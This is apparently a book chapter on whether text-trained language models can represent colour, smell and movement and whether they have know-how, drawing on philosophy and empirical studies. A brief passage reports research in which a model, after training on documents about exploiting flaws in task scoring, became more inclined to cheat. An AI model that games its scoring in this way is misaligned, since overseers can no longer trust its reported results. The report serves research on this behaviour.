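William Molyneux, an Irish scientist and politician, asked his friend Locke about a man born blind who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If the man gained sight and saw the two on a table, could he say which was which before touching them? Molyneux and Locke both thought he could not, because he had yet to learn how a shape that feels a certain way would look. Gottfried Leibniz thought he could, provided he knew that the objects were the cube and the sphere, since he could reason that only the cube has corners.

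Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues studied this question in *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt* (2011). They worked in India with five people aged 8 to 17 who had been blind from birth because of cataracts or damaged corneas, and tested them within two days of surgery on the first eye. The test used 20 pairs of solid shapes that looked like toy building blocks and were large enough for eyes that still saw poorly. A child examined one shape from a pair, then had to pick it out from the two.

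The children chose correctly 98 per cent of the time when they felt the first shape and then the pair, and 92 per cent of the time when they saw the first shape and then the pair. When they felt the first shape and had to pick it out by sight, they were right only 58 per cent of the time, little better than the 50 per cent they would have got by guessing.

The 92 per cent score suggests that the children could see the shapes well enough to tell them apart, so poor eyesight alone does not explain the failure. The philosopher John Schwenkler objected that they might have matched the pictures by some simple feature, such as an outline, without yet seeing them as solid objects. If so, they had no proper view of the shape to connect with the one they had felt. He suggested letting the children move around the objects, or using flat, raised figures. The result therefore counts against an immediate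 match between touch and sight but doesn't settle why there was none.

The researchers were able to retest three of the children. They had become much better at matching what they felt to what they saw, in one case after only five days. Nobody had trained them on the task, and seeing things while handling them in everyday life had been enough.

These children had already learned a lot about shape by touch, and they still needed a few days. A blind person has no such start with colour, because touch doesn't detect it. Someone who knew the colour circle by heart and then gained sight would know how the colours were arranged but not which of the ones in front of her was red. She would be in Marianna's position among the coloured slides until somebody pointed to a colour and named it, or she saw a tomato that she already knew by touch.

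## How well do language models represent colour, smell and movement?

Researchers have also tested what language models learn about senses they lack. Most of these tests use colour, because psychologists have good maps of how similar colours look to people. If a text-only model matches part of such a map, it must have learned that part from text.

### Comparing two similarity structures

Most of these studies use some version of the same method, which requires no judgement about whether the model sees anything.

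1. The researchers choose some items. Red, orange, green and blue, for example, make six pairs.
2. They find out how alike people think the colours in each pair are.
3. They find out how alike the colours in each pair are for the model. They can ask it for ratings, or they can take the list of numbers by which the network encodes each colour word and measure how far apart the lists are.
4. They rank the pairs from most to least alike, once for people and once for the model, and calculate how well the rankings agree.

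Suppose people rank the pairs in the order red–orange, green–blue, orange–green, red–blue, red–green, orange–blue. The model gives the same order, except that it swaps the third pair with the fourth and the fifth with the sixth. A common measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's positions in the two rankings. Four pairs differ by one place, so ρ = 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Another measure, Kendall's τ, would give 0.73 for the same rankings, so scores from different studies aren't always comparable.

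### Colour

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) ran an early test in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, using three models trained only on text, including Google's BERT. In an existing dataset, 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples. The researchers located the 18 most common names on CIELAB, a map of colours in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They then compared the distances between the names on this map with the distances between the models' encodings of the names.

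BERT's best τ was only 0.26, but the agreement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, so BERT had picked up some of the map's structure. For example, violet's nearest neighbours included purple, lavender and pink both on the map and in BERT. A simpler method could extract much of this information. FastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it appears near, scored 0.23. According to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), researchers have since reported related findings for other language models.

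In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) described pairs of stimuli to OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gave three human ratings as examples, and asked how similar the stimuli in each pair were. They identified colours by the six-character codes that web designers use. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of musical instruments. When the researchers drew the ratings as maps, the colours formed the familiar colour wheel and the notes formed a spiral with one turn per octave.

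The human ratings for pitch and consonants were new, so the models can't have memorised them. GPT-4 did about as well on both as the noise in the human data allowed. But it explained its pitch answers in terms of octaves and frequency ratios, so it may have worked them out from theory, as someone deaf from birth could after reading an introduction to music.

A high correlation can also come from a crude match, since a model that captured only the likeness of reds to other reds and blues to other blues would score quite well. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's similarity ratings of 93 colours with those of 426 people with normal colour vision. The correlation (ρ) was 0.77, but distances in the CIELAB colour space alone scored 0.71.

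In a harder test, they removed the colour labels and had an algorithm match the two sets of ratings by their pattern of similarities alone, as one might identify unnamed towns from a table of the distances between them. Guessing would get about 1 per cent of the colours right. The algorithm correctly matched 91.4 per cent of GPT-4's colours, but only 11.8 per cent of GPT-3.5's and 4.3 per cent of those on the CIELAB map. GPT-4's ratings therefore resembled people's in fine detail, and GPT-4 can't simply have been calculating distances on the standard map.

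GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, so this result doesn't show that text alone was enough. Marjieh and colleagues doubt that the images were responsible, because GPT-4 improved on its predecessors about as much for pitch and taste as for colour.

More recent work on models' internal representations is less favourable. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) examined five text-only models and one that also processes images, using people's names for colours in many languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with CIELAB ranged from 0 to 0.2. It peaked in the early to middle layers (successive stages of processing) and fell sharply towards the output. Agreement between different languages' names for the same colours was higher, at 0.15 to 0.7. The paper concludes that the models learned a geometry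 of colour language rather than of colour perception.

The colour names may explain part of the weak match. One of the datasets includes "garden's darkest night" and the French for "girlfriend", which would not tell a person much about the colour either. At the layers where agreement peaked, a simple classifier could sort colours with 96.7 per cent accuracy, so these models seem to encode which colour a name refers to better than they encode how alike the colours look.

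### Words for things we sense and do

Colour is a favourable case for text, because people name colours often and their similarities are well documented. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, covered much more ground. They compared people and models on about 4,442 English words, using ratings from 829 people in one collection and 3,500 in another. The ratings covered 18 dimensions:

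- seven non-sensory ones, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word's meaning is;
- six sensory ones, which were sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body;
- five for movement, which asked how much people experience something through actions of the foot or leg, hand or arm, mouth, torso and head.

A flower, for instance, should score high on smell and low on actions of the torso. The researchers gave the same questions to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, which had learned only from text, and to GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, which had also learned from images. All four models date from 2023.

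For each dimension, Xu and colleagues calculated how well individual people agreed with one another and how well each model agreed with individual people. For each model, the table gives the number of dimensions on which its agreement with people was not reliably lower than people's agreement with one another.

| Model | Non-sensory | Sensory | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
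| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| All four | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

Agreement between individuals is a fairly easy standard to meet, because individuals have quirks and a model whose answers resemble the average can agree with each person better than two people agree with each other. GPT-4 did this for sight and touch. The other three models fell short of even this standard on every sensory and movement dimension.

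Ratings on a single dimension can't show how a word's features combine. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is more similar to noodles than to roses. The researchers therefore treated each word's ratings as a position in space and compared the distances between words, as in the colour studies. The two GPT models' arrangements of words matched people's only slightly less well for sensory ratings than for non-sensory ones, but much less well for movement ratings. The Google models did much worse on both sensory and movement ratings.

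One explanation Xu and colleagues offer is that people seldom describe movements in words. Blind people's patchy knowledge of animals' colours may have a similar cause.

Training on images may have helped, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the dimensions most closely related to sight in people's ratings, such as how easily a word calls up a mental picture. How closely a dimension was related to sight accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains, and about 26 per cent for Gemini over PaLM. But OpenAI and Google made other changes between these models too, and neither has published enough detail to separate the causes. Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, and it performed about as well as GPT-4, which makes it less likely that GPT-4 needed the images.

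### Newer models

Later models have done much better on the senses. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports that larger GPT models matched people's ratings more closely than smaller ones did, though every model's ratings differed more from people's than people's ratings differed from one another. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including some of the leading models from early 2026. In one experiment, the models rated how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to 14 things, including colour, sound, emotion and their own movement. The table gives the correlation with people's ratings for seven of the models.

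| Model | Can process images | Five sensory dimensions | Own movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Yes | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Yes | −0.09 | 0.49 |

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that a large enough model can rate sensory content as well as people do. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored −0.16 on the senses with 8 billion weights and 0.73 with 70 billion. Image training seems to matter less than size. Alibaba's text-only Qwen3 8B scored far higher than Qwen3-VL 8B, its counterpart that handles images, so image training is neither necessary nor sufficient for good sensory ratings.

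Movement is still a weakness for language models. No model scored above 0.70, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Two groups of people would agree at 0.75 or better on each of the 14 dimensions.

The same researchers repeated, with language models, two experiments in which people list whatever properties a word brings to mind. Given "sympathy", someone might write "hug, friends, joy, sun". On 293 abstract nouns, the models mentioned feelings and states of mind less often than people did, and gave more loosely associated words. They listed sensory properties about as often as people did, but for different nouns. The best model's answers correlated with people's at 0.38, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. On the 93 words that the rating and listing experiments shared, the models reached 78 per cent of the highest score the human data allowed in the rating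 task, and 32 per cent in the listing task.

When asked, these models can rate how strongly a word relates to touch or emotion, but they don't draw on this knowledge the way people do when they list associations freely. They resemble Ryle's chess pupil, who could recite every maxim but fail to apply the right one. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a list of associations has no right answer. Chatbot training also explains some of the gap, since base models, which haven't had that training, came moderately closer to people.

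A model may also score poorly on ratings because it fails to use information it already has. Gemma 3 4B's sensory ratings were unrelated to people's, but Chlapanis and colleagues found a feature inside the model, active mostly on words for food, that correlated with people's sensory ratings at 0.575. The correlation is probably inflated because they searched many features to find ones like this.

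In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's sensory and movement ratings of English words. The model's agreement with people about how words relate to each other rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the English score to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's agreement on movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

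This training gave the model no new senses. It may have taught the model to use what it had already learned from text, which would explain why Dutch ratings helped with English words. But the ratings are a numerical form of testimony about what people experience, so the model may also have learned something new from them. Either way, a low score before such training is weak evidence that text can't supply the knowledge.

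Text can also convey something about how objects look. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset in which people looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The researchers gave Llama 3 70B, a text-only model, verbal descriptions of the objects and used its encodings to predict people's choices. The predictions were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for fastText and 33 per cent for guessing.

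There is less work on smell. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,010 questions, and the best model answered 64.4 per cent correctly. Some questions ask which descriptions fit an odour or how pleasant it is. Others ask which receptors in the nose respond to a molecule, which a person could not answer by smelling it. The total score therefore mixes knowledge of how things smell with knowledge of chemistry. Combining a model's answers in several languages improved its predictions, which fits the finding that languages such as Jahai have words for smells that English lacks.

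### What can a written test reach?

All these tests question models in words or examine how they encode words. Trott argues in *Language models and the ineffable* that this creates a general problem for anyone looking for the limits of learning from text. A researcher can test a text-only model for some piece of knowledge only if she can write the test as questions and answers. But if she can, a model could in principle learn to give the right answers from text, without whatever a person relies on to give them. In the extreme case, it could look up each question in an enormous table of stored answers. Trott recommends varying the questions to catch such shortcuts, but the variations would also be in words.

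The blog post *Can a text-only model ever understand things the way we see?* gives the example of asking whether a kilogram of feathers is heavier than a kilogram of iron. To answer correctly, a model or a person needs to know only that weight depends on mass, not what heaviness feels like.

Trott's argument is about what is possible in principle, so it is compatible with models failing written tests in practice. Some text might teach a model which words involve the torso, but apparently the text we have doesn't do so very well. Written tests can also cover things nobody has written down, as the new ratings of pitch did, but they can't detect knowledge that makes no difference to any answer in words.

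Xu and colleagues ran into a version of this limit when they asked models how much they experienced things through the senses. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much human beings experience those things instead. A good answer to that question shows knowledge of truths about people, which Mary already had in her black-and-white room. A text-only model that answers well has acquired those truths from words. Its score doesn't settle whether there is something more to know about a smell, or whether that would be a proposition.

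### Swapping the hues

If a model's similarity structure for colours matched ours exactly, would it know what red looks like? A thought experiment of John Locke's helps to answer this. He imagined that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. Both men would have learned to call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference.

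The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* works out a case of this kind on a circle of hues. Put red at 0°, orange at 45°, yellow at 90°, green at 180° and blue at 270°, and let the difference between two hues, d(x, y), be the smaller angle between them. Now imagine a woman called Invert, whose experience of every hue is the one that other people have of the hue opposite:

I(x) = x + 180°

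When other people look at a tomato and a carrot, they experience red and orange, which are 45° apart. Invert experiences green and blue-green, which are also 45° apart. For a tomato and a leaf, other people experience red and then green, and Invert experiences green and then red, 180° apart in both cases. Turning the whole circle changes no angle between two points on it, so for every pair of hues

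d(I(x), I(y)) = d(x, y)

Invert's similarity ratings would therefore correlate perfectly with everyone else's. She would also call tomatoes red, since she learned the word from people pointing at red things. If her experience of red differs from other people's, comparing ratings could not reveal it.

Human colour vision is less regular than this circle. Yellow is most vivid when it is light, and blue when it is darker. Invert would therefore say that the most vivid blues are lighter than the most vivid yellows, and people would notice. Dark yellow looks brown, whereas dark blue still looks blue. People can also distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. The vision scientist Stephen Palmer has described swaps that avoid some of these problems, such as exchanging only red and green, but other irregularities would still make them detectable.

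These irregularities explain how Kawakita and colleagues could match GPT-4's colours to people's without labels. If the colours had formed a perfectly regular circle, the algorithm could have rotated one set to any of several positions that fitted equally well. It found the right one because GPT-4's similarity ratings were irregular in the same ways as people's. This makes the result stronger than a correlation, because it rules out a model that arranges colours in the right shape but puts the wrong colour in each place.

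Matching the structure of human colour similarities isn't enough to know what colours look like, even if our colours fit that structure in only one arrangement. The irregularities in the structure rule out rearranging the colours we have, but not a different set of qualities with the same pattern of similarities. Ned Block argues that there could be creatures whose visual experience has no such irregularities, and that Locke's case would be possible for them. Something with the human structure may also have no qualities at all. The spreadsheet in which the researchers stored people's ratings has exactly that structure, and nobody thinks it knows what red looks like. On any theory on which Mary lacks something in her room, she could still lack it if she had a perfect table of colour similarities.

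Such a table could still be very useful to somebody who gains sight. The newly sighted person in the previous section, who knew only the colour circle, needed someone to tell her which colour was red. If she knew the full structure, with its irregularities, she might not need to be told. She could compare enough colours to find the one that turns brown when it darkens, identify it as yellow, and work out the others from there. She would be doing what the algorithm did, but only after looking at the colours.

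## Can a system trained on text know how to do things?

Tests conducted only in words are seriously limited for judging whether a system knows what red looks like, but not for judging whether it knows how to write a limerick. Writing, programming, proving theorems and playing chess by notation consist entirely of producing symbols. Someone who types a winning sequence of moves has played chess well, even without a physical board.

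A text-only model can at most describe swimming or building a laser. Even if it explains the front crawl perfectly, it resembles the ski instructor who teaches a jump she can't do. On Stanley and Williamson's analysis, to know how to swim, the model would have to know, of some way, that it is a way for the model itself to swim, and there is no such way. The model therefore has at most the kind of know-how about bodily acts that people credit to instructors. It does perform textual acts, often well, and the question there is whether performing well amounts to knowing how.

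### Learning the move without the rule

Suppose the training text contains a chess game that begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6. After the model predicts the move following Nf3, the training program changes the weights slightly to make Nc6 more likely. This adjusts the model's play directly, without consulting the rules of chess, and any rule the network ends up representing is there because it helped predict the moves.

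Ryle's regress is a problem for anyone who thinks that intelligent action requires first contemplating a proposition. A network can play the chess move Nc6 without contemplating anything beforehand, so the regress cannot start and gives no reason to deny that the network has know-how. If anything, someone who accepts Ryle's argument should be untroubled by a good player who has never stored a maxim.

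But the argument gives no reason to grant know-how either, and Ryle wanted more than correct output. He distinguished habits, which people acquire by drill and repeat the same way each time, from intelligent capacities, in which people learn from earlier performances. He also expected someone who knows how to tie a knot to correct her own mistakes and spot other people's. A model that only ever produced finished sonnets might lack know-how, like the man whose movements happened to spell out Gray's *Elegy* in semaphore. If it can also find and fix a line that doesn't scan in somebody else's sonnet, the comparison looks much weaker.

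Pretraining on games also makes a blunder more likely if the player chose one, so it teaches a model how players of a certain kind continue, which is not quite the same as how to win. This is presumably why it helps to train on strong players' games, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that reasoning can be learned by imitating others who reason successfully. Human apprentices also learn a good deal by imitation, so learning this way doesn't count against a model's know-how. Reinforcement learning, discussed later, rewards the win itself.

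### What would an intellectualist look for?

To conclude that a network knows how to do something, an intellectualist would need to find, beyond good performance, a state inside the network whose content could be true or false, for example that the fourth line of this stanza must rhyme with the second. That state would have to help produce the line and divide the task into steps the network can carry out, as Pavese's practical senses do. It would also have to be knowledge, so the network could not have acquired it by luck.

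Researchers can look for such states by experiment, and Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, offers a standard for deciding when they have found one. She takes it from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 described a kind of knowledge between two extremes, explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program uses explicit knowledge when it looks up "Paris is the capital of France" in a database. Mere conformity is easy to achieve. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform both to the rule that cats have pointy ears and to the rule that they have slitted pupils, and researchers can't tell from its answers on ordinary pictures which rule it uses, if either.

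Davies called the middle case tacit knowledge. The rule isn't written anywhere in the system, but a structure inside it corresponds to the rule and produces the behaviour. In Polanyi's sense, by contrast, a cyclist's knowledge is tacit because she can't state it. A model could state a fact fluently and still have tacit knowledge of it in Davies's sense.

Budding explains Davies's three conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

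1. *Semantic description.* The inputs and outputs are about something, in this case landmarks and cities.
2. *Causal systematicity.* A single mechanism produces all the answers that depend on the same fact. Every sentence about the Eiffel Tower leads to "Paris" through one component, and every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate leads to "Berlin" through another. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would fail this condition, even if it gave exactly the same answers.
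3. *Syntactic structure.* Inputs with the same meaning share a physical feature that sends them to the same mechanism.

Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations fail the third condition. Such a network represents a word by a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern changes with the context, so "coffee" has somewhat different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns share no feature, nothing ensures that the same mechanism handles both, and the second condition fails too.

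Budding replies that the third condition is too strict. The embedding layer of a modern language model turns words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She thinks this similarity is enough for the model to process related inputs through the same mechanism. That seems a fair amendment, because Davies required the shared feature only to guarantee a shared mechanism, and the guarantee is unnecessary if an experiment can find the mechanism directly.

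Her evidence for a shared mechanism comes from work by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022 on GPT-J, an early open model. They disrupted the network's internal activity until it stopped giving the right answer to a factual prompt, then restored it piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. This pointed to certain components in the middle layers. They then rewrote one association there, so that the network placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. Its answers to reworded prompts mostly changed too, while most unrelated facts stayed the same. The edited network also described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. If the network had memorised each sentence separately, changing one would not have changed the others.

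Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to spread or spread too far, and Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing other locations worked about as well, so the tracing method may not show where a fact is stored. Also in 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues showed that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" generally could not answer when asked about B first. If one internal structure stood for the fact, the order should not matter. Meng's team may therefore have edited something closer to a disposition to say "Paris" when the Eiffel Tower comes up than to a representation of where the tower is, which would fit Ryle's view better than Stanley's.

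The experiment also concerned facts about landmarks. To test for know-how, researchers would need to alter, for example, a component involved in rhyme and check whether the model's own verses, its judgments of other people's verses and its corrections all changed together.

### From description to performance

Chatbots routinely follow instructions in a prompt, but it is harder to tell whether a description that a model met only in training can change what it does later. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues tested this in *Taken out of Context* (2023). They trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA on descriptions of invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers questions in German. The training text included no examples of Pangolin doing so. When the researchers then asked the model to answer an English question as Pangolin, it could answer in German. Larger models did better,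 but the method worked only when the training text repeated each description in many different wordings, whereas a person can learn to change a light bulb by reading the instructions once.

Later work found a similar effect with cheating. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents that discussed a tendency to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored. The documents contained no demonstrations, but the model became more inclined to cheat in this way. Training on examples can also affect how models describe themselves. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in the same year that models trained only on examples of risky choices described themselves as risk-takers, although no training text had described them that way.

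These experiments are the closest thing in machines to learning how to behave from a description. They don't show that a description can create a skill from nothing, because GPT-3 could already write German and the description only determined when it did so. Hannah was in the same position with the door code, since she had already opened plenty of doors. Ruis and colleagues found that models' answers to mathematical questions draw on documents that set out or apply a procedure. This suggests that when a model has to learn the method itself, written procedures and examples of their use matter more than facts about the subject.

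### Defining a concept and using it

A person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, and teachers rely on this when they set exams. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked whether the same inference is safe for machines. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that assigns 1 to every string that uses the concept correctly and 0 to every other string, and write *f*\* for the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* such that

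if a person's *f*(x) = *f*\*(x) for every x in S, then *f* = *f*\*

Keystone sets exist because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in the keystone set correctly but its interpretation of the concept, *f*, still differs from the correct one, *f*\*. The name comes from the façades of Potemkin villages.

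The researchers used definitions as the keystone and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to judge whether examples were genuine, write an example that met given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The examples included poems, some from competitions held after the models' training data ended, and posts from an online forum that behavioural scientists had labelled for signs of bias.

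In one exchange, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then, when asked, said that the word did not rhyme. The table gives the share of wrong answers after a correct definition.

| Model | Judging examples (guessing gives 50%) | Writing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
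| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report the first column at twice these values, so that 1 means no better than guessing. A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that doubling only makes the numbers bigger. That is reasonable for the first column, but the post also halves the other two columns, which the paper did not double. Models still got two in five of the writing and editing tasks wrong.

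A greater weakness is that nobody gave the tests to people. The researchers judged by inspection that a person who understood the concept would not make these mistakes. Yet Ryle's chess pupil is a person with the same gap between stating and doing, and the researchers themselves accept that one might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before believing that he understood it. They therefore also required a model to judge some examples correctly before crediting it with the concept. The models did only slightly better on further examples, so their failures were not just a result of definitions being an easy test.

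Next-token training offers a simple explanation of how a model could define a sonnet but fail to write one. It learns to define sonnets from passages that define them, and it learns to write them mainly from sonnets. The two abilities may come to depend on the same internal structure, but the training objective doesn't require it. When a person defines a sonnet, we take the definition as a sign of the knowledge that guides their writing, but in a model it may be a separate ability. An intellectualist can reply that such a model doesn't really know the proposition it recites, or doesn't grasp it practically. Either reply means no longer treating a fluent statement as good evidence of knowledge.

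A second test measured how consistently models judged their own examples. The researchers asked each model for an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, whether the example was genuine. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and OpenAI's o3-mini 0.03. But o3-mini scored 0.66 on an automated test in which each model invented questions, answered them and graded the answers, again with 1 as chance. An error at any stage of that test counts against the model, so the high scores are hard to interpret. Judging one's own examples consistently seems to be different from producing correct ones.

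### Do newer models still show the gap?

These seven models are now old, and later tests on other tasks give mixed results. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compared two OpenAI models on problems about firms choosing where to locate in a market. Across 135 judgements, GPT-4.1-mini stated the right strategy in roughly a fifth to a third of cases, depending on the prompt, and acted correctly only once. GPT-5-mini acted correctly in 7 to 26 per cent of cases. With the most favourable prompt, it stated the right strategy and acted correctly at the same rate, 25.9 per cent, and the paper describes the gap between stating and acting as closed. But the paper's figures also show that in 14.8 per cent of cases the model stated the right strategy and then acted wrongly, so it must have acted correctly about as often without stating the strategy. The newer model acts correctly more often, but its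 actions still don't reliably follow from what it says.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models can use what they recognise about a character's state of mind. On one set of stories, a Llama model identified the mental state 99.4 per cent of the time but correctly answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions about what the character would do or whether the behaviour made sense. On a second set, the gap was never larger than 8.5 points. On a third, Alibaba's Qwen did better at the applied questions than at the recognition ones. Changing the prompt recovered part of the loss, so the model had some of the missing competence but had not used it.

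*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested three frontier models on a harder problem, with five trials each. The models had to work out the law of an invented world, in which quantities in four very different domains decay at the same rate, and then calculate with it. They identified the law in 7 of 15 trials, but no trial passed every stage. Typically, a model that had correctly named the decay then computed its answer with a formula from ordinary physics. Fifteen trials with a strict pass mark can't support a general conclusion, especially now that AI systems prove open conjectures in mathematics. They do show that a model can state an unfamiliar rule and still fall back on a familiar method that its training has made far more likely.

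### Collins's case: the knowledge is in the group

Harry Collins has a different explanation for such failures: language models have learned from the wrong talk. He doesn't object that they lack bodies, because his theory of interactional expertise holds that a person can become fluent in a practice through talk alone. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) argues that intelligence belongs to societies, and that an individual takes it on from the groups she joins, much as a thermometer takes on the temperature of a liquid. Children first learn to speak, and to tell truth from falsehood, in a small and trusting family. Scientists at the frontier of a subject depend on similarly small groups. A language model starts instead with the internet, where every opinion appears side by side.

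To show that the problem isn't simply a lack of consciousness, Collins imagines a newborn who can read and learns about the world only from the internet. In this scenario, the child is conscious but has no way to choose what to trust and forms no stable picture of the world. The comparison is of limited help because no one knows how such a child would turn out, but it shows that Collins's complaint is about upbringing.

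Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, apply this to research. Collins sent several gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper by a physics professor, which argued that the standard detectors could not work. The physicists chose not to pursue it. They had not heard of the journal or the author, the citations ran in a closed circle, and they recognised the type from its hostility to relativity. Such judgements come mostly from conversation, as with Joe Weber's paper. New knowledge also tends to circulate in speech before anyone writes it down, as with the short wire in the laser. A model trained on text gets this knowledge late, so Collins and Thorne think models seem to grow cleverer because people have written more down.

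Collins and Thorne's test is a variation on the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat. The contestant should switch to B, which has the car with probability 2/3, because A still has only its original 1/3. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne suggest this was because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or developers had corrected the answer by hand.

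In April 2025 they tried a new version, in which survivors of an apocalypse play the game with boxes. All 20 models they tested gave "switch" as the answer. All ten people whose answers they used raised the possibility that a survivor would prefer the goat, which gives milk and meat and needs no petrol. A survivor who wants a goat should keep box A, which has a 2/3 chance of holding one.

The contrast is striking but less clear-cut than it seems. Fourteen people replied, and Collins and Thorne discarded four of the answers, including one that was simply "yes", the same answer the models gave. They gave the models only the question, but they first explained the standard problem and its solution to the people, which would make them wonder why the question now mentioned an apocalypse.

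Written discussion doesn't easily explain why ChatGPT perfectly handled another of Collins's variants, in which the doors stay opaque but the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. Collins and Thorne admit that they don't know how it did this. They also predict that models will solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two, because people will have read about it by then. Success would fit their account, but it would equally fit the view that models are getting better at reasoning. A fairer test would give each generation of models newly invented variants and check whether the failure rate falls.

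They have a better explanation for another kind of failure, which they call overshadowing. GPT-4o answered 50 per cent when asked for the chance that a dead cat put in Schrödinger's box would be alive a day later. When asked how a farmer and a single goat could cross a river in a boat that holds both, it described several trips, as in the old puzzle with the wolf and the cabbage. This closely resembles what Ryle called drill, since the model repeated a familiar performance when the situation required a different one. Newer models seem to fail in the same way when they use ordinary physics for calculations in the invented world.

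### Replies to Collins

In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of models to write up a supposed detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two pointed out that a neutron star cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and none pointed out that the signal's frequency would be too low for the detector. But the prompt presented the detection as a fact and asked for an article, so the models may have complied despite having the relevant knowledge. The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on basic questions about gravitational waves and a constant of atomic physics. Two physicists gave its answers about the constant between 6 and 10 out of 10. When the researchers gave it ten fringe papers and told it to treat them as authoritative, the marks fell close to zero. This shows how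 easily someone can misdirect a model, but it is weak evidence about whether the model could have recognised the papers as fringe.

Collins's case is strongest for laboratory science and weaker for work done largely in writing. Programmers hold much of their working conversation in writing, and training datasets include some of it, such as the Ubuntu chat logs. Collins and Thorne treat emails and text messages as a continuation of conversation, but only between people who already know each other face to face. A model trained on the logs has had no face-to-face contact with the group, but its training data includes a good part of what a new member would hear.

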